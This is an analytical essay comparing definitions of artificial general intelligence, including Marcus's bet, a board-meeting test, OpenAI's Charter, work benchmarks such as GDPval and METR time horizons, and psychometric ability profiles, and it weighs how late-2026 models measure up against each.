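| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventions; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
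| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| Most proficient humans | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The terms exclude physical tasks. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may tailor a system to a task if this takes only modest resources. The suggested amount is about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A panel of judges decides, and it can count a task that is technically feasible even if nobody has done it.

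The bet requires eight successes, which makes it harder than it first appears. A system that did everything in the first two rows would have only six, so it would need two more from the last row. Converting proofs could supply one, but the other would have to be a great book, a great screenplay or a great discovery. Readers who commented on Marcus and Brundage's terms objected that hardly any human could do these things. They were right that this rules the list out as a requirement for AGI. Another reader worried that a single lucky success might count, which is a fair concern about legal briefs because one clean brief is little evidence that the next will be clean.

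When Astra came out on 3 September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. Three days later he estimated that Astra might meet one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026). Marcus is a party to the bet, and both estimates come from the model's first week, so they are weak evidence of the position in December.

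There is a fairly good case that Astra can do two of the tasks, learning new video games and formalising proofs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels in its unfamiliar game-like environments. This is direct evidence about learning new video games, although commercial games are usually longer and messier. Astra can also finish the puzzle game Portal in a few hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, but Portal dates from 2007 and its solutions are widely available online. Astra has also formalised OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, though the bet's suggested standard is tougher, at 20 successes out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

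The Navier–Stokes proof found by an internal OpenAI model might also be a candidate for the great discovery, if the judges accept mathematics as science. The evidence on legal briefs is thinner. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes a researcher at Harvey, which sells legal AI, who compares Astra's approach to a discerning lawyer's. The quotation comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, and neither company is neutral.

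Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that even impressive performance on individual tasks is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. They look for flexibility in new situations, which fixed sets of tasks measure poorly. This is slightly at odds with Marcus's own bet, which uses a fixed set of ten tasks that developers have been able to prepare for since 2024. But the tasks differ so much that preparing for eight of them would probably require something fairly general. Success on eight is a much better sufficient condition for AGI than success at chess, and keeping the tasks secret, as Ng proposes, would improve it further.

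### Where a board meeting fits

In the board-meeting test, as in Ng's, the system does real professional work through a computer. The work requires reading, finance, judgement and conversation together, so a method as narrow as chess search could not do it well. Unlike Ng's judge, the board tells developers in advance exactly what the job is.

A meeting is also short, verbal and hard to score. If eight directors share a two-hour meeting equally, each speaks for 15 minutes at most, and in practice managers take up much of the time. A system could fill its share with questions that suit almost any set of board papers, such as what would happen if sales fell by a tenth, or who is responsible if the project runs late. These are good questions, but a program could pick them from a list of 20 without having understood the papers.

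Ordinary board meetings are a weak test of an AI, as they are of human directors, because a poor contribution can easily pass unnoticed. The other directors may not have read the papers closely enough to see the mistake. If the board follows bad advice, the loss may appear two years later, when nobody can say whose remark led to it.

The test would be stronger if it used unfamiliar companies, preferably small ones in different industries, with board packs written after the model's training ended. The system then couldn't rely on what it had read about the company, and its developers couldn't tune it to one board. The testers could also plant errors, such as a cash forecast that contradicts the loan agreement 80 pages later. Asking stock questions wouldn't reveal these errors, and checking whether the system found them would make at least part of the test easy to mark.

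Many meetings are necessary because one good performance, like that of the single AI board in the experiment with human boards, may be luck. Suppose judges compare the system's comments with an experienced director's on the same board papers and must choose the better set. If the two are equally good, the system has a 50% chance of winning any one comparison but only about a 2% chance of winning at least 15 out of 20, so a result like that would be hard to dismiss as luck.

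The judges should also not know which comments came from the machine. This is easy to arrange for the reader, since an editor can put both sets of comments into the same style. It is much harder for the participant, because its voice and speed may show that it is the machine. Judges could read an edited transcript instead, but that would remove the timing and tact that distinguish a live discussion from a written one.

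Checking outcomes later is the most valuable change, but also the slowest. The Chinese site 虎嗅's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that a San Francisco shop run by an AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Each approval might have sounded reasonable in conversation, but their combined effect showed up in the accounts. Running a company is a more demanding test than advising one. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, puts the odds of 100,000 AI agents building an Nvidia at 0%.

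A board only advises and decides, and its results depend on managers, competitors and luck, so it is fairer to score forecasts than profits. Before each meeting, the system and the directors could write down probabilities for events that the papers leave open, such as whether a new plant will open on time. A standard penalty is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast that the plant will open on time has a penalty of 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. Over a few hundred forecasts, the average penalties would show whose judgement was better, but not whether the system had raised its doubts when the directors would listen.

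Even with all these changes, the test would cover only one occupation. A system that passed would almost certainly be broad, because unfamiliar companies involve unfamiliar law, technology and people. But it might still be unable to learn a video game or train as a call-centre operator. Ng's test includes surprise jobs to detect such gaps.

### Do job tests ask too much?

No person can do most jobs. An accountant can't fly a plane or repair a lift, and nobody doubts that accountants have general intelligence. If a machine must do most human jobs to count as AGI, it must be able to do a wider range of jobs than any human who has ever lived, which sounds more like a definition of superintelligence. Ng's test has the same difficulty if the judge can pick any job and compares the machine with someone skilled at it, because the machine would in effect be competing against a different specialist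 each time.

The usual reply is that a person can learn many jobs, even though each person knows only a few. Most adults could learn to work in a shop, a warehouse or a call centre within weeks, though far fewer could become surgeons. This is a good reply, but it changes the test. A fair test would give the machine a job it doesn't know and the training a new employee gets, then compare it with other newcomers. Nilsson's preference for systems that people can teach supports such a test, as does the training period in Ng's example.

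Job tests are most convincing when they include something the system cannot have known beforehand. A machine that could already do thousands of jobs might never need to learn one during the test. Refusing to call it AGI for that reason would seem unreasonable while the jobs stayed the same. But jobs change, and a system that could only do last year's version of each would soon need its developers to retrain it.

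### Verdicts on the four versions

The AI can pass the ordinary form of the board-meeting test today, since experienced directors find its comments worth acting on. Passing isn't enough for AGI, because the job is known in advance and a person filters the results. If the AI beat experienced directors on unfamiliar board papers, with judges who didn't know who wrote which comments, it would have shown wide knowledge and good analysis, but only in written comments on one kind of document.

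The participant would provide better evidence, because human directors can probe its remarks and change the subject, as Turing wanted the interrogator to do. A participant that performed well on many unfamiliar boards, while people tried to find its limits, would have a serious claim to be AGI under a single-task definition. The deployed systems have no such record, so they do not qualify under that definition.

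Whether the voting director passes depends on which of the other versions casts the vote, because voting adds almost nothing to the test. SKAI's record shows this, since it has approved practically everything.

The continuing member comes closest to what Nilsson and Ng wanted. If it joined a company its developers had never heard of, received the same introduction as a new human director, and improved at least as much as that director over a year, it would have learned a demanding job by doing it. Job tests are better suited to measuring this human ability than any other. Because this would still be only one job, the natural next step would be to move the same system to a call centre without rebuilding it.

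## Definitions that count paid work

An AI that could work in both a boardroom and a call centre would have shown that it can do two jobs. Definitions based on paid work consider jobs across the whole economy. The best-known one, in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It resembles Nilsson's employment test but adds a threshold. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles published that year by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, are more about the present and less about AGI. The Charter's definition is still worth examining closely, because nearly every word in it can be interpreted in more than one way.

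### What the Charter's words leave open

"Highly autonomous" rules out a system whose every result a person must check. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, estimated that experts could save time and money by trying a model, inspecting its work and doing the task themselves if the result was poor. The expert would still have to recognise good work. But most employees have a manager, so it seems fair to allow the machine as much supervision as a competent employee gets.

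"Outperform" could mean doing better on quality, speed or cost. If a machine's translation is slightly worse than a professional's but a thousand times cheaper, many customers will prefer it, yet it is unclear whether the machine has outperformed the translator.

"Economically valuable work" includes nursing, plumbing and cooking, since the Charter makes no exception for physical jobs. AI is improving at controlling robots. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, against 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. But controlling a simulated robot is much easier than fitting a real boiler, and the main benchmarks of paid work leave out physical jobs. Even a perfect score on those benchmarks would satisfy the Charter only if desk work made up most of the economy's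 valuable work.

### Four ways to count "most"

"Most" presumably means more than half, but that could be more than half of all tasks, hours, wages or jobs. Suppose a system can do only 80% of the tasks in every job. It passes easily if we count tasks but scores zero if we count jobs, because it can't do any job completely.

Counting hours or wages gives results in between, depending on which tasks the system can't do. Imagine an economy with equal numbers of consultants and clerks, who all work 40 hours a week. Each job consists of ten tasks, and the system can do eight of them. The consultant's two remaining tasks take 24 hours a week, while the clerk's take eight.

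| What we count | Consultant, $60 an hour | Clerk, $15 an hour | Share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Hours | 16 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 60% |
| Wages | $960 of $2,400 | $480 of $600 | 48% |
| Whole jobs | None | None | 0% |

The same system is AGI by tasks and hours, just misses by wages, and isn't close by jobs.

Tasks are the least reliable unit, because anyone can change the percentage that a system can do by splitting "answer emails" into five separate tasks. Wages fit the words "economically valuable" best, and whole jobs fit "highly autonomous" best. But counting whole jobs can hide large job losses. If a system left five clerks with eight hours of work each per week, one clerk could do all of it, so an employer could dismiss the other four even though the system can't do the whole job. This is possible only if the remaining tasks can be separated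 from the rest. A clerk who has to read all the letters to answer the difficult ones hasn't saved much time.

### Single documents and complete projects

Patwardhan and colleagues used wages to choose which jobs to test. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then picked the mostly digital occupations in each with the highest total wages. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. These tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts then compared unlabeled work from the model and a human.

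In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. Models have improved enormously since then, so the figure is now mainly historical. It also includes ties, which wouldn't count as outperforming anyone. The experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so the figure depends somewhat on who did the grading.

GDPval gives the model one attempt and all the information it needs. The model can't consult anyone. People at work often have to find out what the task is before they can start. The models did worse when the researchers gave them less context.

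*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead tested AI on 240 complete projects, mostly collected from freelancers, including video games, architectural designs and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compared the AI's files with the human's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's files as the commissioned work.

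The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, which were also in the GDPval comparison, did worse. The evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables and missing parts in 36%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio, images, written reports and code for interactive charts.

Scores here also depended on whether projects were counted by number or by dollar value. Manus completed projects worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%, which is half its score by number of projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each completed 2.1% of projects, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 and Grok's only $858. These results are also from October 2025, so they are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 would earn.

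### Newer tests of office work

For their benchmark *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked more than 250 industry experts for projects they had already finished, many of which had taken days or weeks. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, from finance to manufacturing. One task is to move a running cheetah from one video into another, which requires tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours. Wherever possible, a program checks the output against the expert's own.

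The researchers report how many tasks an agent completed in full and its average score, which gives partial credit. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex harness performed best, completing 24.0% of tasks overall.

| Difficulty | Completed in full | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest tasks | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Tasks chosen to cover every field | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Hardest tasks | 0% | 11.2% |

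AGI Society doesn't specify whether Astra's 59.3% in September is a completion rate or an average score. GPT-5.5's average across the three groups is roughly 42%. Astra is clearly ahead on either measure, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on which one the 59.3% is.

Scores on AutomationBench have also risen since Astra's 41.4%. By November, Fable 5.2 had reached 51.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 53.9%. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) took both scores from Anthropic's table, which makes Carbon's lead more believable, since Anthropic had no reason to overstate a Google model's score.

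*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whether an agent can complete a long piece of work on a real computer. The agent has to carry information between applications, use old records and cope with changes during the task. OpenAI reported 72.6% for Astra. Anthropic reported 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on a later version, OSWorld 2.1, so the difference may not be due entirely to the models.

### How long a task can be

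METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures the length of the tasks an AI can do, using a method explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the time a person needs. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

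The horizon measures a task's difficulty, and the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being a coin toss on each one. GPT-5, which had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of tasks of about that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks it always completed could get a lot of reliable work out of it.

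In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reported that the horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests contained few tasks that long. Claude Mythos Preview then reached about 16 hours, above which METR considered its measurements unreliable.

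METR therefore added harder tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

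A time horizon alone can't show whether an AI meets the Charter's definition, because it doesn't measure the share of paid work the AI can do. We would also need to know how much paid work consists of tasks shorter than the horizon, and whether the AI does that work as well as it writes software. METR expects horizons for different kinds of paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

### Why the same models score high and low

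Partial credit explains some of the difference. Suppose a project has ten parts, and a system has a 90% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. Its average score is 90%, but it completes the whole project only about 35% of the time. A client would reject a house plan with a missing staircase, however good the other nine parts were.

Another reason is that models handle some kinds of material better than others. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) put time horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models had trouble seeing what was on the screen. The recent OSWorld scores suggest this weakness has shrunk.

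Specialist knowledge matters as well. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The agent often wrote an improvised script where a professional would have opened the proper design software. Models that know a great deal may still make these mistakes because much professional knowledge is about how to do things and rarely gets written down.

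None of these tests measures learning on the job, which matters in nearly every job. An employee who did excellent work every day but had to start afresh each morning would be hard to keep on. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which has agents run a simulated business, points out that benchmarks such as GDPval end as soon as the agent reaches its goal. They therefore can't test whether an agent would learn from its work, as a continuing board member needs to.

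### Missing ability or slow adoption?

Sun and colleagues observe that AI's gains on benchmarks haven't led to comparable use in many professions. One explanation is that employers are slow to adopt new technology. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread, because laws, habits and procedures had to change first. In May 2026, Faster, Please! argued in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* that a new record for autonomy wouldn't by itself persuade companies to hand over control. If slow adoption is the explanation, AI could meet the Charter's definition years before it had much effect on employment.

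The other explanation is that the systems still lack abilities that real jobs need. AI companies are a good place to look for evidence, since their staff are keen to use AI and know how to. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam analysed data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models, and found that the models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

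Measurement explains part of this gap. METR times people who are new to the task, and an expert who already knows the code might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave a gap of at least three or four times. Researchers may also give AI the tasks they find most difficult or describe badly, although Naam did adjust OpenAI's figure for ambiguous and impossible requests. I therefore wouldn't read the 16 minutes as a precise limit, but it's hard to explain the whole gap unless AI lacks some ability.

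Tests at the research institute Epoch AI support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the institute's own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Slow adoption can't explain that result, because the institute had already given the models the tasks.

Newsroom America mentions a METR study which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. This is compatible with Hong's result, since a tool can double a team's speed without being able to replace anyone in it. Slow adoption could plausibly explain why firms don't use AI for more single tasks, but lack of ability seems a better explanation for why AI hasn't taken over whole jobs.

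Definitions that count paid work also differ on whether machines must outperform workers or replace them. Aguilera Briones concludes that economic definitions can't give a verdict without evidence that machines have replaced workers. That seems stricter than OpenAI's Charter, which only requires machines to outperform people. Machines can do that without replacing anyone. Chess programs outperform grandmasters, for example, but people still pay to watch grandmasters play. The Charter also doesn't require machines to make money, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a threshold of $100 billion in profit. For desk work, current systems may well meet the Charter's definition if we count tasks, but they fail it if we count jobs.

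### A director's year

Published lists of directors' duties rarely include hours, so the table below shows an invented year of work for a part-time director of a medium-sized company. The last column is a judgement about the AI systems of late 2026.

| Task | Hours a year | Could AI do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the board papers and prepare questions | 50 | Probably |
| Check figures against earlier papers | 10 | Probably |
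| Research competitors and new laws | 12 | Probably |
| Comment on draft policies and minutes | 8 | Probably |
| Compare proposals with alternatives | 5 | Probably |
| Take part in board and committee meetings | 50 | Unproven |
| Talk to managers and other directors between meetings | 40 | Unproven |
| Visit sites, and assess the chief executive | 25 | No |

The reader can do most of the director's work when it is counted by tasks (five of eight, or 62.5%), but less than half when it is counted by hours (85 of 200, or 42.5%). A participant that could also contribute competently to meetings would add 50 hours and reach 67.5%, so whether an AI can do most of the work by hours depends almost entirely on live discussion.

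Much of the remaining work happens between meetings. A finance director might admit over coffee that the forecast is optimistic, but only to someone she has known for a while. Assessing a chief executive means comparing years of promises with results. The continuing member might learn to do some of this, but it would need a body, or a colleague with a camera, to tour a factory. If the job is counted as a whole, even the continuing member fails, and the voting director also faces the legal obstacle.

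Hours may also be a poor measure of a director's value. Companies usually pay directors a fixed fee, and a shareholder might think that nearly all of it pays for the few hours in which the board refuses a bad merger or dismisses a failing chief executive. On that view, a system could do the other 190 hours of work perfectly and still provide little of a director's value.

Even a perfect artificial director wouldn't meet the Charter's definition on that basis alone, because directors do only a tiny share of the world's paid work. A system could also meet the definition by outperforming people at most paid work, yet still be a tactless director that nobody confided in.

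### Cheap work and unpaid work

The price of work tends to fall when machines can do it, so a system can stop meeting a definition based on economic value without losing any ability. Suppose a system can do work that earns $60 of every $100 in wages, which is enough to meet the definition. Competition then cuts the price of that work by nine tenths, to $6, while people still earn $40 for the rest. The system now does $6 of every $46 worth of work, or about 13%, and no longer meets the definition.

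The obvious reply is to use prices from before AI could do the work. Mazeika and colleagues do something like this by valuing each project at what the freelancer's work originally cost. They also calculate how much cheaper the same set of projects becomes when the buyer can choose between a person and any AI that does acceptable work. They call this fall in cost "autoflation". With this measure, the falling prices that caused the problem become a sign that AI is succeeding.

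But a fixed list of work gets out of date. When electronic calculators replaced the people who did sums for a living, those people learned other jobs that the calculators couldn't do. Mazeika and colleagues argue that AI is different, because a system that could do all of today's remote work without special tuning would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs too. This argument is convincing for a system that does all remote work, but much less so for one that does most of it, because the new jobs might consist largely of things it can't do.

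Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose tasks by their share of GDP, because many tasks aren't worth the price of the best models. Their benchmark instead covers 11 fields where better AI is most valuable, such as chip design and law, and leaves out government and real estate. That makes sense for someone deciding which model to buy, but a system could score highest in all 11 fields and still do very little of the work that most people do. The benchmark therefore doesn't help much in judging whether a system meets the Charter's "most".

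Another objection is that a lot of valuable work is unpaid. People bring up children, look after elderly parents and run football clubs without appearing in wage statistics. This work could be valued at what it would cost to hire somebody to do it, which is reasonable for cleaning or driving. That works less well for visiting a lonely friend, because the friend wants to see a particular person.

Whether it matters that a definition leaves out unpaid work depends on what the definition is for. Someone who wants to predict the effect of AI on wages can leave it out. The omission is a worse fault in a test of general intelligence, because whether work is paid doesn't affect how much intelligence it takes. Charity trustees often read the same kind of papers as company directors and argue about the same kind of budget without pay. It would be odd to count this work towards AGI when an AI does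 it for a company's board but not when it does it for a charity's.

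## Definitions that score a profile of mental abilities

Some researchers define AGI by mental abilities and ignore what the work earns, because analysing a charity's budget takes the same abilities as analysing a company's. They test abilities such as reasoning, memory and perception separately and compare the results with people's. The set of scores is called an ability profile. Falling wages can't change a profile, but somebody has to choose which abilities to include and how to decide from the scores whether a system is AGI.

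### DeepMind's levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues laid the groundwork for these definitions in *Position* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI". They reviewed nine earlier accounts of AGI and concluded that a definition needs two scales, one for how well a system performs and one for how broad it is.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
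|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

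A general system must reach a given level on most mental tasks to be rated at that level. In September 2023 the leading chatbots wrote short essays and simple programs at the Competent level but were still at the Emerging level on most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. Morris and colleagues therefore classed them as "Emerging AGI".

The percentiles compare a system only with people who have the skill in question, so they are harder to reach than they sound. If one adult in ten can analyse a set of group accounts, a system has to outperform 95% of all adults to reach the median of those who can, which is the threshold for Competent.

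The levels are useful because rival definitions can be placed on the same scale. Morris and colleagues put Agüera y Arcas's view, that chatbots were already AGI, at Emerging, and consider the definition in OpenAI's Charter a closer match for Exceptional. Two people who disagree about whether a system is AGI might therefore agree about its level.

But the paper doesn't list the tasks, so "most" is as unclear here as it is in the Charter. The paper also gives breadth only two values, narrow and general. As *Defining AI Agents* notes, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) criticised this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* and proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many different tasks a system masters.

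The models of late 2026 are hard to place. They probably beat the median skilled adult at most short written tasks, and would be Competent if those were the only tasks that counted. But Morris and colleagues also treat learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help as prerequisites for generality, and they don't specify how much learning is enough.

### Ten faculties and a human sample

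DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), again with Morris and Legg as co-authors. The paper divides the mind into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

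The proposed test has three steps. Researchers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, keeping the tasks private so that developers can't train on the answers. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty.

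Burnell and colleagues describe three hypothetical profiles but have not published one of a real model. A system below the human median on even one of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten would do well in many situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

This is a big change from the 2023 paper. The comparison group is easier to match, because it is ordinary adults instead of people skilled at each task. But a weakness in a single faculty is now enough to show that a system lacks human generality, whereas under the earlier rule a system only had to meet the standard on most tasks.

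Most humans would fail the middle standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all of them. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten. A machine that exactly matched a typical person, including their weak spots, would also fail.

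Two of DeepMind's founders have set thresholds at opposite ends of this range. Legg has long described AGI as a machine that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, and has more recently called this "minimal AGI". Morris and colleagues place his description at the Competent level. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says AGI must have all the cognitive abilities that humans have, including the creativity that Einstein needed to devise general relativity. Even a system at the 99th percentile might not meet Hassabis's standard, since no practical sample of adults is likely to include an Einstein. A board-meeting system could meet Legg's standard without ever having an original idea.

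### The well-educated adult in a hundred points

Hendrycks and colleagues have gone further and scored real models. They define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they base this definition on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built this theory by giving large numbers of people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together. For example, if people who remember lists well also tend to remember stories well, the two tests may draw on the same ability. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

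The definition uses ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, and a score of 100 means AGI. Each ability is divided into narrower ones worth a few points each, and a model usually has to reach a threshold to earn them. A model gets two points for common sense if it scores above 85% on a test of everyday physics and above 80% on a test of everyday morality. It gets two points for science if it would earn the top grade in at least two of physics, chemistry and biology in the exams that American high school students take for university credit.

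Induction, or working out a hidden rule, is worth four points. Hendrycks and colleagues test it with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the solver finds the missing piece of a pattern. They present the puzzles once in words and once in pictures. In each format, a model gets no points if it does worse than the median person, one point if it scores between the median and the 90th percentile, and two points if it scores higher.

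These are the results for GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
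| Total | 27 | 57 |

Many well-educated adults would fall short of 100 too. Full marks require university-level calculus and probability, a good ear for rhythm, and a score in the top tenth on Raven's puzzles. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100 represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, rather than someone with a degree. A machine that failed only the calculus would therefore score below 100 but do no worse than most lawyers.

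Some of the point values are also debatable. Planning is worth one point, while a natural voice and keeping up a natural conversation are together worth three. That weighting might be reasonable for a board's live discussion, but it seems odd for a measure of general intelligence.

### Why storage scores zero

Retrieval means recalling what one already knows, and storage means retaining new information. To test storage, Hendrycks and colleagues teach a model something, start a new session, and ask about it after up to a week of other activity. They might introduce several invented people with jobs and hobbies, then ask two days later which one is the botanist. In another task, the model must lay out a balance sheet to a standard that the user explained earlier in the week. The model can't use external tools.

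GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero because developers freeze a model's parameters after training. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) explains that such a model can't learn anything lasting from the people who use it. It can handle a long document within a session, but remembers nothing from it in the next one.

Developers can work around this by putting old conversations back into the model's input or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" because they use one ability to hide the lack of another. They argue that putting everything back into the input takes a lot of computation and stops working when a task involves weeks of accumulated detail. They suggest that a real solution might be an add-on that keeps adjusting the model's numerical weights as it gains experience.

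Whether a file of notes counts as storage depends on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues ban external tools but give internet search as their example, so it isn't entirely clear whether they also ban notes kept by a harness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the human sample the same tools. They admit that allowing tools can spoil a test, since a system that looks up a historical date hasn't shown that it remembers the date. A board-meeting system with good notes might therefore score close to zero for storage on Hendrycks's profile and quite well on Burnell's.

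No official score exists for the models of 2026. In August the website run by Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), published in November, used the old scores. Newer models would certainly do better on some abilities. GPT-5 got no points for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback. Hendrycks and colleagues link this ability to ARC-AGI-3, on which Astra did well. But a model with zero for storage and full marks on everything else would reach only 90.

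Khoja, who helped write the definition, estimated in October 2025 that the chance of a public model scoring above 95 was 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. Khoja later reported more confidence in that forecast because of newer models. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to fix the weaknesses in vision, hearing and speed, and think only storage needs a breakthrough.

### How the total is added up

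A system can score zero on one ability and still have a high ordinary average. If it scores 90 out of 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, its average is 81, so it would count as AGI with a threshold of 80. It would fall below the same threshold if the definition used the lowest score, which is 0, or the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores and takes the *n*th root. The geometric mean is also 0 because anything multiplied by zero is zero.

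The choice doesn't matter if the threshold is 100, because an average can only be 100 if every score is. Hendrycks and colleagues can therefore use a simple average and still refuse to call a system with no lasting memory AGI. Aguilera Briones points out that psychometric definitions require a system to match people across the whole profile, so doing better than a well-educated adult on many tasks isn't enough. Khoja's threshold of 95 is nearly as strict, since a system can't average 95 if any of its ten abilities is below 50.

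The rule matters a great deal when people describe progress, though, because GPT-5's score of 57 sounds like more than half of a human mind. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total could mislead and recommend publishing the profile alongside it.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a total that penalises uneven profiles. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*:

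M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the *n* abilities. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. The result approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* becomes extremely negative. Fourati calculates the result for every *p* from 1 down to −1 and averages them. On this measure GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7 and GPT-5 from 58 to 24. The 58 is GPT-5's total in the first version of the definition.

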